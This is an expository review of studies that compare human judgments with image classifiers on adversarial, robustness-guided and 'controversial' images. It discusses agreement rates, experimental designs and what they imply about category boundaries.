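Changes designed to fool a network can also affect people's answers, though usually much less. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) found this effect in people who saw altered photographs for less than a tenth of a second. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that people's accuracy fell by less than 10%, while networks confidently misclassified the same photographs.

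Even a small effect suggests that people and networks respond to some of the same patterns. Robust classifiers seem most likely to match people closely, because adversarial training makes metamers easier for people to recognise, and attacks on a robust CIFAR-10 network sometimes changed what people saw.

### Guessing a network's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to "think like a machine". The first experiment used 48 patterns that AlexNet had labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". Participants saw each pattern with AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from another pattern, and guessed which was AlexNet's. They were right 74% of the time. In seven more experiments, participants faced harder choices or saw other images, including patterns like television static and photographs with a patch of noise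 in one corner.

Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants did better than chance. Dujmović and colleagues used the same data to calculate how often, on average, participants agreed with the network.

| Images and choice of labels | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
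| Patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static, eight images to match to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, original digit ruled out | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3-D objects with altered textures, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

With 48 labels, someone who guesses will match the network on about one of the 48 patterns. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, plus half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that this rule would count 45% of people guessing at random as agreeing with the network. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on even half of the patterns. Nearly all of them had noticed something the network responded to, but this was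 seldom enough to identify the network's label.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people used rough features such as colour to rule labels out. For example, the network labelled a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", which is a good guess among random labels but less obvious beside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". In a test of ten patterns with four labels each, where guessing would give 25% agreement, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the other labels were random and 28.5% when the researchers picked similar ones.

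Another test used 20 patterns to which nearly all of ten networks gave the same label. When the rival labels were similar, two networks agreed more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10%.

The hand-picked labels bias the test in the other direction because the researchers chose them to be tempting, so the 28.5% is no more neutral an estimate than the 74%. Zhou and Firestone describe people's responses better when they compare the patterns to a cloud that looks like a dog without appearing to be one. A classifier that must choose a label can't express the difference between looking like something and appearing to be it. They also remark that the sticker that makes networks output "toaster" looks quite like a toaster. But they doubted that people could detect the faint changes of a typical attack, some of which are too small to alter any pixel on a monitor.

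### Two versions of the same photograph

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested much fainter changes. They altered photographs to fool a group of ordinary networks, then showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a given class. Participants had no time limit. Both versions showed the same object, so the object gave them no reason to prefer either.

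The table describes three experiments, using "cat" as the example. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for how far the share of people's choices in the direction the networks predicted exceeded 50%.

| Original photograph | First version | Second version | Bias, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | Raises networks' confidence in "cat" | Lowers it | 3 to 5 |
| Something else | Raises confidence in "cat" | Same change, flipped left to right | 5 to 7 |
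| Something else | Raises confidence in "cat" | Raises confidence in "truck" | 5 to 7 |

Almost 400 people took part in each experiment. The changes moved pixel values by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 out of 255, and larger changes had larger effects. At 2/255, people in the third experiment chose the predicted version 52% of the time, while a network that wasn't used to design the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. One person would need to make about 2,500 choices for a 52% preference to be two standard errors above chance.

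The three comparisons compensate for one another's weaknesses. In the first, a change could make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. The second flips the change, which preserves its size and overall statistics but means it no longer lines up with the objects in the photograph. The unflipped version looked more distorted, though a further test indicated that people weren't choosing on that basis.

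In the third, people gave different answers about the same two pictures depending on whether they were asked about cats or trucks. A general preference for sharper or more distorted pictures can't explain that difference. The drawback is that some questions can sound absurd, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

An earlier experiment in the paper showed people images briefly, with changes of up to 32/255. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with these changes than with the same changes flipped upside down. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that changes this large may simply hide useful parts of the picture. When viewing time was unlimited, people still made more errors with the unflipped changes (13.5%) than with the flipped ones (8.9%).

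People made few errors when they had to name a single altered photograph, even at 16/255, so the altered photographs are still adversarial inputs. The changes moved people's judgments slightly towards the new class, but not across the boundary.

Convolutional networks and transformers both produced image changes that biased people's choices, although transformers are designed less like the visual system. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to subtle statistical patterns in natural images that both people and networks are sensitive to. When people compared the two models' images directly, they chose the transformer's as the better example of the target class 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. The transformer's changes also followed edges in the photographs more closely than the convolutional network's did.

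Some of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues considered incomprehensible may therefore slightly influence people. But the networks did not predict well which pictures would affect people most. Across the three experiments, the correlation between the bias in people and the bias in a network not used to make the pictures was only 0.13 to 0.29.

### Changes guided by robust networks

The effect on people is much larger when a robust network guides the changes. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran PGD on four versions of ResNet50. One had ordinary training, and the others had adversarial training within an ℓ2 radius of 1, 3 or 10. They allowed changes of up to 30 in ℓ2 distance. Random noise of that size doesn't affect people's answers, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

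People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose among nine kinds of animal. When the network trained at radius 3 guided the changes, about 90% of their answers differed from the original class. When the search aimed at a particular class, they chose that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Changes guided by the ordinary network had almost no effect, as did blending in part of a photograph of the target class within the same distance.

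Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so brief viewing doesn't explain the result. The method also worked on arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media, where people chose the target class 55% of the time, and on pure noise, where they chose it 70%.

A distance of 30, spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 values, changes each value by about 20/255, so these changes aren't necessarily faint. But their size alone doesn't explain their effect. Changing every value by 16/255 in Veerabadran and colleagues' 256 by 256 pictures gives an ℓ2 distance of about 28, and people still recognised the original objects. The tasks differed, but Gaziv and colleagues found the same contrast between ordinary and robust guides within a single experiment.

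Gaziv and colleagues call these short routes between classes "wormholes". If people now see a frog instead of a dog, and the network's answer has also changed to "frog", the picture is a counterfactual input. We therefore can't assume that the human label stays the same within an ℓ2 ball of radius 30, as Tramèr and colleagues had already suggested with their goldfinch and pineapple.

It isn't clear how many of the pictures had a new label that people agreed on, because the 60% is an average over pictures and people, with a minimum of two viewers per picture. Perhaps everyone agreed with the new label for 60% of the pictures and no one did for the rest, or perhaps every picture divided people 60 to 40. Both would give the same average, but they imply very different human boundaries.

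Robust networks also remained more sensitive than people. Changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as much as those of a second network trained in the same way. Training at a larger radius didn't steadily close the gap, because changes made using the network trained at radius 10 disrupted people's answers less than those made using the network trained at radius 3.

Gaziv and colleagues leave open how often a robust network predicts a change in people's answers that doesn't happen. Following the directions in which one network's answer changes fastest is an inefficient way to find out. Comparing two networks is a more direct way to find mistakes, because wherever they disagree, at least one mispredicts people's answer.

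### Controversial stimuli

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, built a test on this idea. A controversial stimulus is an input to which two or more models give clearly different answers. For models A and B and classes such as 7 and 3, they score an image by the smallest of four numbers:

min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

Here p_A(7) is the probability that model A gives to the presence of a 7. If A gives 90% to a 7 and 5% to a 3, while B gives 80% to a 3 and 10% to a 7, the score is 0.8. The score is high only if each model gives a high probability to its own digit and a low probability to the other model's digit. The researchers used a search that starts from random noise and changes the pixels to raise the score, aiming for at least 0.75.

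This search doesn't need the norm ball that an ordinary attack uses to keep the human label the same, because researchers can ask people what they see in the finished image. It may look like a 3, a 7 or nothing recognisable. Golan and colleagues regard an adversarial example as a special case in which the true labelling replaces the second model.

Nine digit classifiers were tested on 100 ordinary digits and 720 controversial images, on which two classifiers disagreed. Thirty people rated how likely each image was to contain each digit, so they could report several digits or none. When two ordinary classifiers disagreed, the image often looked meaningless to people, and both classifiers were wrong. When an ordinary classifier disagreed with one that had ℓ2 adversarial training, the image showed traces of a digit, usually the one the robust classifier had chosen.

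ABS, the model that learns to generate each class of digit, predicted people's ratings best. On CIFAR-10, the best of seven models was a network trained both to classify images and to model their distribution, followed by the two adversarially trained networks and then the ordinary ones. No model on either task predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of other people's ratings did.

In a 2026 Zuckerman Institute interview, *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte takes these results as evidence that human vision also uses generative computations. However, the ranking depended on the images, and ABS predicted people's ratings of ordinary digits less well than the ordinary classifiers did.

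### Four robust models and sixty people

When Golan and colleagues set two robust models against each other, people often couldn't recognise the resulting images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, consider this an indirect test of the boundary between classes, because training a classifier to tell lions from race cars doesn't teach it what to do with images that show neither. They kept the images more natural by searching through the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet:

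1. Choose two robust ImageNet models and give each a different target class, such as "lion" for the first and "race car" for the second.
2. Describe an image by 130 numbers. Of these, 128 are the generator's random input and two set the mixture of the target classes.
3. Generate 22 candidates and compute −log p₁(lion) − log p₂(race car) for each. This is lowest when each model is certain of its own target.
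4. Move the search towards the better candidates and repeat, for up to 500 rounds. The search needs only the models' outputs, so it doesn't depend on their gradients.
5. Run the search at least eight times and keep the three most controversial images.

The study used two convolutional networks and two transformers, all trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of 4/255. There were six pairs of models and 56 ways to assign two of eight classes, and three images for each combination gave 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 images, choosing between the two target classes and saying whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Ten people judged each image.

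On images designed to make two models disagree, each model gave the same answer as an individual person 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority answer among the other nine people who saw the image matched that person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

The four models' scores had to average 50%, so a score near 50% doesn't show that a model matches people poorly. Each answer matches exactly one of the two models compared on an image, so their scores on that image add up to 100%. All four models also appeared in the same number of images. The actual average was (51.3 + 50.8 + 49.3 + 48.6)/4 = 50.0%.

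Two almost perfect models could get the same scores. In the two-coordinate example, where people use only the sign of x₁, suppose one model uses the sign of x₁ + 0.1x₂ and another uses the sign of x₁ − 0.1x₂. Each agrees with people on about 97% of a circle centred on (0, 0). But on the parts of the circle where the two models disagree with each other, each agrees with people exactly half the time.

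Reznik and colleagues reply that the design didn't force every model to score near 50%. When they simulated people whose answers followed one model's preferences, that model scored 85.5% to 87.9%. They are right, but the other three models would then have averaged about 38%. The real result shows that none of the four predicted people much better than the others on these images, but it doesn't measure how close any of them is to people overall.

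The same constraint applies to the images on which all ten people agreed, where the models scored 45.3% to 54.5%. These images also show that two robust models can disagree about a picture even when people don't, so the models' disagreements aren't confined to ambiguous pictures.

### Models that played no part in the search

Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models, which Reznik and colleagues didn't use to make or select the images. The design didn't fix these models' average score at 50%. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, a gap of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). Guessing gives 50%, so the models' agreement with people was a little over half as far above chance as people's agreement with each other.

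Individual models ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%. The four original models scored 64.6% to 72.0% on images designed to divide the other three, so much of what the search exploited was specific to the models it targeted. Metamers show a similar pattern, as those that people can't recognise are often unrecognisable to other networks too. The 17 models agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, no more than they agreed with people, so robust training evidently hadn't given them one common boundary that differed from the human one.

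The 67.3% would probably be higher on ordinary photographs, since the search was for images that robust models get wrong. It wasn't for images that divide people, so the comparison with the 81.3% is somewhat unfair to the models. Searching for images that divide people is difficult because nobody can query a person thousands of times. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* used models of individual people instead, and the resulting images steered pairs of people towards different answers significantly better than random baselines did.

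Dujmović and colleagues' objection about answer options also applies here. Someone who sees a metallic shape and has to choose between "lion" and "race car" will probably pick the car without recognising one, so some of the agreement between people may come from guesses like this. Confidence ratings offer a partial check. When people said they were certain, most other viewers gave the same answer about 93% of the time, so people had a definite, shared opinion about many pictures.

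Reznik and colleagues also tested no ordinary models. Their results show that a considerable gap remains between robust models and people, but adversarial training may still have narrowed it, as Golan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ranking suggests.

### A shared direction without a shared boundary

A change to an image can push people and a network in the same direction even when their boundaries are far apart. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* nevertheless takes the results of Veerabadran and colleagues and of Gaziv and colleagues as a sign that networks and people may have similar boundaries.

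The model in the two-coordinate example uses the sum x₁ + 2x₂. Starting from (1, 1), the fastest way to lower this sum reduces x₂ twice as quickly as x₁, and the model's answer flips after a distance of 1.34. People use only x₁, so their answer flips when x₁ reaches zero, at a distance of 2.24. The input is adversarial between these two distances and counterfactual beyond the second. The change that flips people's answer is about 1.7 times as large as the one that flips the model's, not far from the factor of two that Gaziv and colleagues measured.

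Now suppose an ordinary model uses x₁ + 20x₂. Its answer flips after a distance of 1.05, but people's answers would change only after about 20. A change that fools this model still moves x₁ by about 0.05 in the direction people respond to. That is too little to alter what anyone calls the input, but it might bias a choice between two versions, as in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments.

The first model is similar enough to people that following it can move an input across their boundary, but its own boundary is at a 63-degree angle to theirs. It labels (1, −1) minus and (−1, 1) plus, and people give both points the opposite label. A search that follows the model's steepest direction from (1, 1) would eventually change both the model's label and people's, but it would never reach either of those points. A search for inputs on which the model disagrees with another model could find them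 quickly.

Gaziv and colleagues followed the steepest direction, whereas Reznik and colleagues looked for disagreements. This difference seems enough to reconcile their results, although the two studies also used different networks, classes and kinds of adversarial training.

Work on the brain partly supports the idea of a shared direction. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used networks to predict brain scans of people looking at photographs. Ordinary networks predicted the responses about equally well, but changes to the photographs too faint for people to notice could shift their predictions drastically. A change designed for one ordinary network mostly failed to affect the predictions of others. Changes designed for robust networks carried over better and fitted what each brain region is known to respond to, such as faces or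 places. But nobody scanned people while they looked at the altered photographs, so the agreement is among models of the brain.

*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) comes closer to a direct test. It reports that subtle changes to what primates see can push activity in a high-level visual area towards a pattern the experimenters chose. However, this doesn't establish where one category ends and the next begins.

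Adversarial training gives little reason to expect a network's boundary to match people's far from the training photographs. It penalises a network for changing its answer within a small radius of each photograph, and most possible images lie farther away. Gaziv and colleagues' most effective network was trained at a radius of 3, a tenth of the distance at which people's answers often changed. Reznik and colleagues' images didn't have to be near any photograph. At such distances, a network's boundary depends on other influences, including its design and training data.

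Reznik and colleagues don't expect higher RobustBench scores alone to bring models closer to people. Among their 17 extra models, agreement with people had no significant correlation with robust accuracy, size or accuracy on clean photographs. Seventeen models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and all were already among the most robust available. The comparison also can't separate the effect of robustness from differences in design and training data. That would require training the same network at several perturbation radii and showing people the images on which those versions disagree.
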